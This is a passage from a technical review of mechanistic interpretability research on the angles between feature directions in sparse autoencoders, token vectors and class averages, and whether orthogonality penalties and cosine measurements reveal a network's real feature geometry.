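The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 70 latents active on average, the nearest-neighbour cosine was 2.7 times lower than in a BatchTopK SAE. Absorption fell by 65% and composition by 15%, while explained variance was slightly lower. Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and each cell below gives the results in that order.

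| Design | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Explained variance | Absorption | Composition | Removing spurious cues (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 / 0.517 | 0.784 / 0.704 | 0.371 / 0.490 | 0.527 / 0.413 | 0.144 / 0.060 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 / 0.327 | 0.843 / 0.769 | 0.220 / 0.148 | 0.490 / 0.461 | 0.308 / 0.103 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 / 0.149 | 0.811 / 0.722 | 0.015 / 0.022 | 0.349 / 0.323 | 0.385 / 0.191 |
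| OrtSAE | 0.112 / 0.107 | 0.836 / 0.762 | 0.095 / 0.070 | 0.340 / 0.316 | 0.322 / 0.151 |

The same number of random directions would have an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.07 in Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The penalty therefore removes most of the overlap that training had added.

Most downstream results at layer 12 matched BatchTopK's, including automated interpretability scores, sparse probing, and a test of changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others. Deleting latents to remove a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, worked 6% better than with BatchTopK.

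Some of the apparent gains follow almost directly from the penalty. The composition score comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first and found that many break down into simpler parts. In the OrtSAE tests, the second SAE had to rebuild each direction from an average of four out of 16,384 directions, and poor reconstruction counted as a sign that the latents were atomic. Random directions would also be hard to rebuild, although they aren't features.

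The count of distinct features has the same weakness. A latent counted as unique if its cosine with every latent in the other SAE was below 0.2. By this test, 9% of OrtSAE latents and 1.5% of BatchTopK latents were unique, but most random directions would pass it too. The fall in absorption is better evidence, because absorption depends on which latents are active on which words.

Korznikov and colleagues also give examples of BatchTopK latents that are close to a sum of a few OrtSAE latents. Till had proposed looking for such sums. A latent for the token "Queen" splits into one for "Queen" and one for titles and royal concepts, and a latent for "jaw" splits into "jaw", the mouth, and the letters "aw". The examples had to pass a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95, so they don't show how often such a split is possible.

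### Choosing which overlaps to penalise

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a nearest-neighbour penalty depend on how active the latents are, as well as how close their directions are. The penalty for each latent and its nearest neighbour is the sum of the two latents' activation norms over a batch of inputs, multiplied by the squared cosine between their directions (or by zero if the cosine is negative).

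The lengths discourage absorption, whereas an L1 penalty can encourage it. Suppose a parent feature and its child are orthogonal, each with the value 1 when present. In a batch of five inputs, four contain only the parent and one contains both. With one latent per feature, the L1 penalty is 6 and the lengths add up to √5 + 1 = 3.24. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the L1 penalty falls to 5.41, but the sum of the lengths rises to 2 + 1.41 = 3.41. The cosine factor also discourages absorption, since it is 0 for the separate latents and 0.5 after absorption.

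On Gemma-2-2B, this method produced less absorption and slightly lower cosine similarities than OrtSAE, with no loss of reconstruction quality. A Matryoshka SAE still had the least absorption but reconstructed less well. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

Penalising close pairs can also miss a latent that combines many features. If a direction is an equal sum of nine orthogonal directions, its cosine with each is 0.33. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) instead penalises directions that a small second SAE can rebuild from a few parts, and trains the two SAEs together. In GPT-2 large, this lowered the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, but increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. The correlation and the interpretability score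 are not calculated from the dictionary directions, so they are more independent evidence than a composition score.

The new latents included separate ones for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". But when Levinson made the penalty about three times stronger, reconstruction error rose by 13–20% and the latents' activity became more correlated than with no penalty. Levinson attributes this to a strong penalty separating directions even when they share real structure.

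*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises interference instead of overlap among the general latents at the top of a hierarchy. The penalty is on the dot product between one latent's encoder direction and another's dictionary direction. For two features 60 degrees apart, the exact readouts would bring this penalty to zero without changing the angle between the features. The penalty can't reach zero for every pair in an overcomplete dictionary, but it doesn't assume that the features themselves are orthogonal.

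### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Less overlap could make features easier to edit one at a time, even if the original network's features do overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) pursue this in *Superposition Without Interference?* by changing the model as well as the dictionary.

Their theorem concerns a network that reads each feature with a plain dot product along that feature's own direction. If an edit raises feature j by δ, the reading of every other feature k changes by δ(dₖ·dⱼ). An ideal edit would change only feature j. Averaged over n features with directions of length one, the expected squared difference between the model's output probabilities and the ideal ones is at most

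½‖A‖² [E‖(G − I)z‖² + δ²(n − 1)μ].

z is the list of feature values, G is the Gram matrix of the directions, and μ is the average squared cosine between different directions. A maps feature values to output scores, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The first term in the brackets is the interference present before the edit, and the second is the interference that the edit adds. If the values are sparse, independent and centred on zero, both terms are proportional to μ.

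The theorem gives a reason to reduce overlap, but the bound can be very loose. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, (n − 1)μ is 27.4 even for the best arrangement. If ‖A‖ and δ are both 1, the edit's term alone is at least 13.7, while the squared distance between two probability distributions is at most 2. The bound also wouldn't apply to a network whose readout directions already correct for overlap.

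In the experiments, Miller and colleagues penalised the squared inner products of all pairs within a random sample of 1,024 latents at each step. The procedure had two stages:

1. They took a pretrained SAE with 65,536 latents and continued training it on mathematical problems, with the penalty and with 20 active latents per token.
2. They froze its dictionary and inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, so that all information had to pass through it. They then fine-tuned the model's attention weights and the rest of the SAE.

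They did this with three penalty strengths and with no penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, did not differ significantly between the four settings. Neither did scores on an interpretability test in which another model matched a latent's description to one of five text snippets. Those scores were between 37% and 47%, compared with 20% for guessing.

To test edits, the researchers found 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 word problems about men. They put each name into each problem, then switched off its latent and activated one of the other 11, which gave 3,960 cases. The model used the new name in 62.2% of cases without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. The old name almost always disappeared, and accuracy was about the same in all versions. When they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and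 still got the right answer.

The evidence that edits had fewer side effects is weaker. One measure was the share of the original answer's text that survived the edit in the same order. It was 0.763 without the penalty and 0.773 with the strongest one, but 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker ones. Names are also an easy case, since changing one shouldn't affect the calculation. The strongest penalty left about two thirds as many latents in use, so the models differed in more than the angles between their latents. In a smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties also made name swaps more successful.

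Miller and colleagues take the high overlap without a penalty as confirmation that features don't tend towards orthogonality on their own. But that overlap is between SAE latents, and it could come from how the SAE was trained. Accuracy stayed level, which shows that Gemma-2-2B can learn to solve these problems using directions that overlap less. But the model was fine-tuned around a fixed dictionary, so the experiment doesn't show which directions it used before. Knowing that the model can learn to use such directions may be enough for someone who wants an editable model, but it can't validate a dictionary meant to describe the original.

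### Artefact or structure

If the overlap between an ordinary SAE's directions is an artefact of sparsity training, penalising it brings the dictionary closer to the network's features. But the overlap may instead reflect real relations between features, which the penalty would then hide. Both explanations can hold in the same dictionary, for different latents.

Good reconstruction doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for ordinary royal words and (1, 1) for "Queen". The network might have orthogonal features for royalty and for the word "Queen", both present on "Queen". Or it might have a single "Queen" feature along (0.707, 0.707), which overlaps with royalty because the two are related in meaning. The activations are the same in both cases, and either dictionary reconstructs them perfectly. A penalty on overlap favours the orthogonal dictionary in both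 cases, so we would expect the split of the "Queen" latent seen in OrtSAE under either explanation.

A small loss of reconstruction quality is no more informative about which explanation is correct. Under either one, the orthogonal dictionary needs two active latents for "Queen" instead of one, which leaves fewer for everything else on that input. Researchers also choose the strength of the penalty partly by its effect on reconstruction. Jin and colleagues used the strongest penalty that didn't make reconstruction worse, so the lack of a loss in their results partly reflects that choice.

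There is nevertheless good evidence that ordinary SAEs exaggerate overlap. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the nearest-neighbour cosine ranged from 0.112 to 0.549 depending on the SAE design, so most designs must misrepresent the network's angles. The Matryoshka SAE reached 0.148 without a penalty on angles. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs also created false overlap on the artificial tree of concepts in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Jin and colleagues prove that L1 and TopK training can favour such overlap, but their proof assumes that the true directions are orthogonal, so it can't show that this holds in a real network.

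The dictionary with the lowest cosine isn't necessarily the most accurate. The Matryoshka SAE missed real overlap in the same tree, and related words did overlap in the networks that Prieto and colleagues studied. A penalised dictionary with nearly random angles is weak evidence that the network's features are nearly orthogonal, because the penalty pushes towards those angles either way.

A better test would train SAEs with and without the penalty on data with known feature directions, some orthogonal and some overlapping. A good method should remove the false overlap and keep the real overlap. A simple calculation suggests that a penalty like OrtSAE's would do this better for common features than for rare ones. Take two features that are 60 degrees apart and never active together, each with its own latent. Turning each latent away from the other by an angle θ adds a reconstruction error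 proportional to sin²θ and makes the penalty proportional to cos²(60° + 2θ). If the reconstruction term has 100 times the weight of the penalty, the total loss is lowest when the latents are 61 degrees apart. This angle rises to 68 degrees at 10 times the weight and 84 degrees at equal weight. Reconstruction error counts for more when a feature is active more often, but OrtSAE's penalty gives every latent the same weight, so the latents for rare features would end up almost orthogonal.

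The closest existing experiment is the artificial tree, but none of the designs tested on it had an overlap penalty. The main evaluations of OrtSAE and of the methods of Jin, Levinson and Miller used language models, whose true feature directions are unknown. The word networks of Prieto and colleagues would be a more realistic test than the tree, because their features are correlated as they are in real text. If a penalised SAE still arranged the months in a circle, that would be evidence that it preserves real structure.

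When the true features are unknown, researchers can check whether the same directions reappear when they change the SAE. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* argues that if a set of atomic features exists, larger SAEs should recover a growing set of stable features, and it finds this pattern in two embedding models. If directions are stable, their overlap is less likely to be an accident of one SAE's size or training data. But two SAEs trained with the same sparsity penalty could also share the same error, so the comparison would need to vary the training objective too.

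## Angles measured in trained models

A penalty on overlap partly determines the angles in a dictionary, so evidence about a network's own geometry has to come from vectors trained without such a penalty. Researchers have measured angles between the token vectors in language models' output layers, between the directions in ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and between the average activations for different classes in image classifiers. Most of these cosines are small, but so are the cosines between random directions, the baseline for comparison.

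### Token vectors in language models

A language model's output layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated each token as a feature and computed the cosines between all pairs of token vectors in models from the OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The mean squared cosine fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, but they found the data too noisy to fit a line.

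No token vector had a length of zero, so these models represent every token. The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. If tokens count as features, we can conclude without measuring any angles that the output layer has more features than dimensions.

The 1/d trend is weak evidence about how training arranged the vectors, because random directions follow it too. The spread of the cosines is more informative, because all absolute cosines are equal in an arrangement that meets the Welch bound. In toy networks whose features occurred about equally often, Liu and colleagues found that the cosines between the best-represented features had a smaller spread than those between random vectors.

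The average can also be low even when each token overlaps strongly with a few others. If each token in GPT-2 had ten closely related tokens at 60 degrees to it, the mean squared cosine would rise by only about 4%.

Related tokens seem to overlap in this way. The token groups that Miyashita found in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an average cosine of 0.25. Miyashita's selection method explains little of this, because among about 150,000 random token vectors, the 20 that scored highest on a singular vector would have an average cosine of only about 0.01.

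Token vectors are readout directions, and a readout direction can point well away from the matching feature direction. The angles between token vectors therefore don't determine how the model represents its predictions in earlier layers.

Liu and colleagues also used the 1/d trend to explain why wider models predict text better. In their toy networks, interference between overlapping features made the loss fall in proportion to 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Shi and colleagues caution that measurements on the output layer do not identify the mechanism behind loss scaling in the rest of the network.

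### SAE directions in language models

In an early comparison, *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained each SAE on activations from all of a model's layers and found that its directions overlapped only slightly more than random ones. The cosines were shifted slightly towards positive values, and large ones were a little more common. But the comparison covered all pairs of latents, and close neighbours are a tiny fraction of those pairs.

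Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour shows a much larger difference from random directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) did this for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and found substantially higher nearest-neighbour cosines than for random directions. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, although those that ever activated were not typical latents. The OrtSAE tests found a similar gap for the ordinary SAEs used for comparison.

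Close neighbours often belong to larger clusters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) linked directions in an SAE for Mistral-7B if their cosine was at least 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. For GPT-2, it used spectral clustering. For each cluster of more than three latents, it counted how many principal components were needed to capture at least 80% of the variance. The median number of latents per component was 1.67 in Mistral-7B and 2.18 in GPT-2.

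These ratios should also be compared with a baseline, because capturing 80% of the variance rarely takes every component. If all pairs of directions in a cluster had the same cosine, the ratio would be between 1.25 and 1.5. The clusters therefore occupy fewer dimensions than they have latents, but the difference is smaller than the raw ratios suggest.

Some overlap between related latents disappears in a larger SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examined SAEs for a Gemini model and selected the latents that best detected the prefix "a" or a two-letter prefix such as "ab". Among these 22 latents, the median cosine was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active latents per input, so its width may not be the only reason for the drop. Hedging would produce this pattern if the smaller SAE had mixed a shared "starts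 with a" feature into several latents.

A cosine near −1 can mean that two latents represent opposite ends of one axis. SAE latents usually can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs two latents with opposite directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies such pairs with an antipodality score, which approaches 1 only when both the encoder directions and the dictionary directions are nearly opposite. It would be a mistake to count such a pair as two strongly interfering features.

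The angle between two latents also doesn't determine whether they are active on the same inputs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two latents can point in the same direction but never be active on the same input, or be orthogonal but have identical activity, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. In practice, direction and activity can be closely related. Leask and colleagues compared latents in two GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes and found that, for pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variation in how similar their activity was.

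One way to measure superposition with an SAE doesn't use angles at all. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation across many inputs. They then define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

and divide it by the number of neurons. If 1,000 latents have equal shares in a layer of 500 neurons, F is 1,000 and the ratio is 2. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M it was highest in the early MLP layers. However, if an SAE splits one feature between two latents, F counts both of them, even if they point in the same direction.

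### Class averages in image classifiers

The most regular angles come from image classifiers. When training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly, with about the same number of images in each class, the final-layer activations for each class gather around their average. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class averages have equal lengths and equal angles between them. They form a regular simplex, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron seen from its centre. Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho named this pattern neural collapse in 2020.

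The cosine c between any two of K class averages follows from the fact that they now add up to zero. Scale them to length one and take the dot product of one of them with the sum of all K. This gives 1 + (K − 1)c = 0, so

c = −1/(K − 1).

With 10 classes the cosine is −0.11, and with 1,000 classes it is −0.001.

Subtracting the mean makes the average cosine negative. Any K vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1), regardless of how training arranged them. The evidence for neural collapse is that the individual cosines are nearly equal, not that they are negative.

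The simplex isn't evidence of superposition either, because a network that gave each class its own orthogonal direction, with equal lengths, would produce the same shape after subtracting the mean. A simplex for 1,000 classes also needs only 999 dimensions, fewer than many classifiers have in their final layer.

### A large dictionary for a vision model

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. On average, 8 latents were active per image patch, and the SAE explained more than 88% of the variance.

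One study compared the cosines between directions in a learned dictionary with those of random directions and of an approximate Grassmannian frame, which keeps the largest overlap as small as possible. Most pairs had small cosines, but large ones were more common than in either baseline, so training had moved the dictionary away from minimal overlap. Some pairs were nearly opposite, including latents for white and black shirts and for vertical and horizontal lines. The directions were also concentrated in part of the space. Latents that mattered most for the same task, such as estimating depth, overlapped more than randomly chosen ones.

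To make the results more stable, Fel and colleagues required each direction in their SAE to be a weighted average of real activations, an unusual constraint that probably contributed to the overlap. Real activations contain several features at once, so they can overlap even when the features are orthogonal. For example, if two activations each contain eight orthogonal features of equal strength and share two of them, their cosine is 0.25. Random weighted averages of activations would be a fairer baseline than random directions. The constraint doesn't explain the nearly opposite pairs as easily, since averages of activations that share features tend to have positive cosines.

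The overlap was only weakly related to which latents were active together (correlation 0.28). Even that may overstate the relationship, since linear reconstruction alone tends to produce a positive correlation, as Fel and colleagues note.

The table collects the main measurements. For SAEs, the baseline in the last column assumes random directions spread evenly over the whole space.

| Vectors | Model and dimensions | Statistic | Measured | Baseline |
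|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, various widths d | Mean squared cosine | Roughly proportional to 1/d | 1/d |
| Multi-layer SAE latents | Transformers of width d | All pairwise cosines | Slightly more large positive values than the baseline | Mean 0, standard deviation 1/√d |
| BatchTopK and ReLU SAE latents | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, 2,304 | Average nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.354 and 0.549 | About 0.09 |
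| Latents for prefixes starting with "a" | Gemini, SAEs of two sizes | Median pairwise cosine | 0.144 in the smaller, 0.008 in the larger | 0 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | Mistral-7B (4,096) and GPT-2 (768) | Median latents per principal component | 1.67 and 2.18 | 1.25–1.5 for equal cosines |
| Class averages, mean subtracted | Image classifiers with K classes | Cosine of each pair | Close to −1/(K − 1) | Average of −1/(K − 1), but with more spread |
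| SAE latents built from averaged activations | DINOv2, 768 | All pairwise cosines | More large values than the baseline, some near −1 | Typical size 0.036 |

### Circles, spirals and other curves

Some properties don't have a single direction whose angle can be measured. Lee and colleagues list studies that found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year as circles. Other studies found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers used in two-digit addition as spirals. Shi and colleagues point out that such examples don't establish how common these shapes are.

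If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle around the origin, Monday has a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday, −0.22 with Wednesday and −0.90 with Thursday. The network can represent the day as one property with two coordinates, like a position on a clock face. The two coordinates can have orthogonal directions, and the cosine between Monday and Tuesday then only reflects how close they are in the week. If each day were a separate feature instead, these cosines would imply severe interference.

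Even these cosines depend on what the researcher subtracts first. If all seven activations also contain a shared "day of the week" vector, perpendicular to the circle and as long as its radius, the cosines become 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, although the circle is unchanged.

The angles between SAE latents also depend on the dictionary, even when the circle they represent is the same. Four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, can represent every point on the circle, and the cosine between any two of them is either 0 or −1. An SAE could also place many latents around the circle, each active over a short stretch. Neighbouring latents would then have a cosine of 0.97 with 26 latents and 0.998 with 100.

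Counting latents with very close neighbours is one way to look for curves that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) covers finely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found few such latents for Gemma-2-2B, but many for Inception-v1, an older image model. The Gemma-2-2B result is evidence against SAEs covering many curves this finely at the layer studied. It doesn't rule out circles, because an SAE may represent a circle with only a few latents.

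For other shapes, the angle leaves out part of the information. Lee and colleagues describe a recurrent network that represents token position in concentric layers, so distance from the centre matters, but cosine similarity ignores it. On a spiral where ten numbers make one full turn, 3 and 13 are at the same point on the circle but different points along the axis, and a single angle can't express both facts.

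Fel and colleagues suggest a more general alternative to treating features as directions. They found that DINOv2's representation of a patch's position in the image shrinks to a two-dimensional sheet in the final layers. They propose that each activation is a sum of several mixtures, each of a few landmark points, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours. A concept would then be a region near a landmark. Moving an activation along a fixed direction would bring it closer to the landmark at first, then carry it past. If their hypothesis is correct, the angle between two landmarks depends on where the researcher places the origin.

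### Dictionaries from different random seeds

One should check that a second SAE learns the same directions before treating the angles in the first as facts about the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in random seed. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

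In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents reappear across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the share of these rarely reappearing latents, but it levelled off at about 8%.

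Removing a set of the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents often responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the subspace they occupied in one SAE closely matched the subspace in another, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Each SAE found the plane but divided it up differently. The angle between two latents in such a plane therefore depends on the seed, even though the plane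 itself is reproducible.

Stable latents can have unstable angles too. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows a latent to turn by about 45 degrees between runs. Two latents that are orthogonal in one SAE could turn towards each other and nearly coincide in the next, and both would still count as stable. A stricter threshold would allow less turning, but fewer latents would count as stable. To test whether angles are reproducible, researchers would need to match latents across runs and compare the cosines between the same pairs in each run.

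Dictionary size also affects which directions an SAE learns. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one. The smaller SAE reconstructed activations considerably worse on inputs where these latents were active, so the latents captured something it had missed. Any average over the smaller dictionary leaves out their directions.

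### Directions that stay near their random start

An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well before its directions have moved far. In one JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end. Most directions were still close to their random starting points.

The researchers then forced each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training. They compared these restricted SAEs with ordinary ones on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents.

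| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions held near their start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 |

With 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature direction is close enough to any starting direction for a restricted SAE to reach it is practically zero. Yet the restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on interpretability and editing. The paper presents this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in every comparison across models, layers and types of frozen SAE, so being free to move their directions helped.

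This result weakens evidence of near-orthogonality much more than evidence of overlap. If each latent's direction stays near its random starting point, and the directions move independently of each other, the cosines between them will stay close to their random values. An SAE could then have a nearly orthogonal dictionary even if the network's features overlapped strongly. But directions that start out random and don't move wouldn't produce a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.35.

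### Choosing a random baseline

Overlap above the baseline also needs careful interpretation, because 1/√d is the right baseline only if the activations use all d dimensions equally. Fel and colleagues point out that if activations vary much more along some directions than others, more of an SAE's latents will lie along those directions. The latents' directions then overlap more, regardless of what the features are.

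This effect can be large. If activations effectively vary in only 100 dimensions, as in the truthfulness study discussed in the section on linear probes, two random directions in those dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1. The nearest neighbour among 65,536 such directions has a cosine of about 0.40, which is higher than the 0.354 measured for the BatchTopK SAE. The effective number of dimensions in Gemma-2-2B may be much larger, but the example shows that a nearest-neighbour cosine several times the usual baseline could arise without any clustering by meaning.

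A better baseline for angles would draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used such directions as fixed dictionaries. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for directions spread evenly over the space, so matching the covariance makes a difference.

Training SAEs on a network with random weights would provide a second check. Gerasimov and colleagues used this control for stability and found that the stable group almost disappeared when GPT-2's weights were random. Automated descriptions of the latents could still score highly, so a convincing description wouldn't have revealed that the weights were random. If the clusters of related latents also disappeared in a random network, that would be evidence that they depend on what the model learned.

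### Which measurements hold up

The results for token vectors and class averages avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on an SAE. Token vectors are part of the model, so their cosines don't vary with an SAE's seed or dictionary size. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, related tokens have much higher cosines than random vectors would, even though the average cosine over all pairs is low. The even spacing of class averages is also reliable, but it is compatible with orthogonal class directions.

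It is well established that ordinary SAE dictionaries for language models contain closer neighbours than evenly spread random directions would. It is less clear how much of this overlap comes from the network rather than the SAE. Different SAE designs give very different amounts of overlap for the same model, and the latents for prefixes became nearly orthogonal in a larger dictionary. Overlap between related features in the network is still plausible, since networks trained on word statistics place words that occur together along similar directions. But the cosine between two particular latents is weak evidence of such overlap unless it reappears across SAE seeds, sizes and training objectives.

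Subspaces are more reliable than individual directions. Unstable latents in GPT-2 occupied similar subspaces in every run, and the plane of a circle doesn't depend on how many latents an SAE places in it. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the plane for days of the week is orthogonal to the plane for months than whether "Monday" is orthogonal to "January". Principal angles compare whole subspaces, so measuring them doesn't require choosing axes inside either plane.

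## Whether angles show how the model uses its features

The angle between two features depends on the coordinates as well as on the features, so even a precise measurement of it may not show much about what a network does. Some researchers have therefore replaced the ordinary dot product with one derived from the model's vocabulary. Others have kept the ordinary one and tested whether it predicts the side effects of editing a model.

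### One network, many angles

Suppose the next layer receives Mh, where h is a layer's activation and M is a weight matrix. If we multiply every activation h by an invertible matrix D and replace M with MD⁻¹, the next layer receives MD⁻¹Dh = Mh, so the network's outputs don't change. But each feature direction w becomes Dw, and most choices of D change the angles between these directions.

In the 60-degree example, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.5, 0.866), let D have the rows (1, −0.577) and (0, 1.155). Multiplying by D leaves w₁ at (1, 0) and moves w₂ to (0, 1), which makes the two directions orthogonal. With feature values of 2 and 1, the activation changes from (2.5, 0.866) to (2, 1). A neuron in the next layer that read the first feature with the weights (1, −0.577) now uses (1, 0) and still receives 2. Another choice of D would put the same two directions 10 degrees apart.

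*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* tried this on two small image classifiers by changing the coordinates just before the final layer and undoing the change in that layer's weights, so the predictions stayed the same. The cosine similarity between the activations for two images changed by 0.13 on average in the network trained on handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in the one trained on small photographs. In both networks, about eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest after the change.

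Other quantities don't depend on the coordinates. When D changes the feature directions, the readout directions change to compensate, so the dot product between a readout direction and a feature direction stays the same. The interference a given neuron picks up is therefore the same in any coordinates, and so is any linear relation between features. If three features satisfy w₂ = w₁ + w₃, no change of coordinates can make all three orthogonal. In 2,304 dimensions, a change of coordinates can make any 2,304 linearly independent directions orthogonal, but every other direction in the dictionary must then overlap with at least one of them.

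*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that "networks represent concepts linearly" is a family of hypotheses, each with its own rule for when two representations count as the same. Right angles between features are meaningful only if that rule distinguishes representations whose angles differ.

### How much freedom a real architecture leaves

The argument above requires everything between the activation and the next weights to be linear, which is often false. Inside an MLP layer, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons before it can't generally be undone afterwards. The only changes that can be undone are reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number. Multiplying different neurons by different numbers still changes angles, but smoother functions such as GELU don't allow this rescaling.

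No such function acts on the entries of the residual stream, but most transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by a multiple of its Euclidean length and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which can be merged into the next layer's weights. Rotating the whole stream preserves lengths, so it leaves the outputs unchanged if every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated with it. Rotations also preserve angles. A general change of coordinates alters lengths, so it would change the outputs.

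So any change of basis in the residual stream that leaves such a model's output exactly the same also preserves angles. This is only weak evidence that the angles are meaningful, because the normalisation step uses the ordinary geometry to compute just one number per token. A network could satisfy that constraint and still use its features in ways that have little to do with the cosines between them.

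Angles inside attention heads can vary more freely without changing the model's outputs. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so an invertible linear change to the queries can be undone in the keys. Likewise, an invertible linear change to a head's value matrix can be undone in its output matrix. Position encodings that rotate queries and keys restrict the changes possible in the first case but not in the second. The outputs therefore place little constraint on the angles between value vectors inside a head.

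Training can still favour some coordinates over others. For example, weight decay penalises the Euclidean norm of the weights, so it can favour one network over another that computes exactly the same function.

### An inner product based on the vocabulary

The same freedom exists in a language model's output layer, between the token vectors and the final activation they are multiplied with, called the context vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the training loss depends on these vectors only through the model's output probabilities. Transforming the token vectors and applying the compensating change to the context vectors leaves those probabilities the same, so the loss doesn't favour the ordinary dot product as a way to measure angles. A normalisation step before the last layer may keep a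 model from storing such a change in its existing weights, but the change itself would not affect the loss.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on which concepts can vary separately. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change from English into both at once. A causal inner product makes the directions for any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. A concept's direction here is the one shared by token differences such as "queen" minus "king", so it is a readout direction.

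Finding such an inner product by listing concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary. If one draws a word at random from it, the values of two separable concepts should be uncorrelated. This leads to the formula

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

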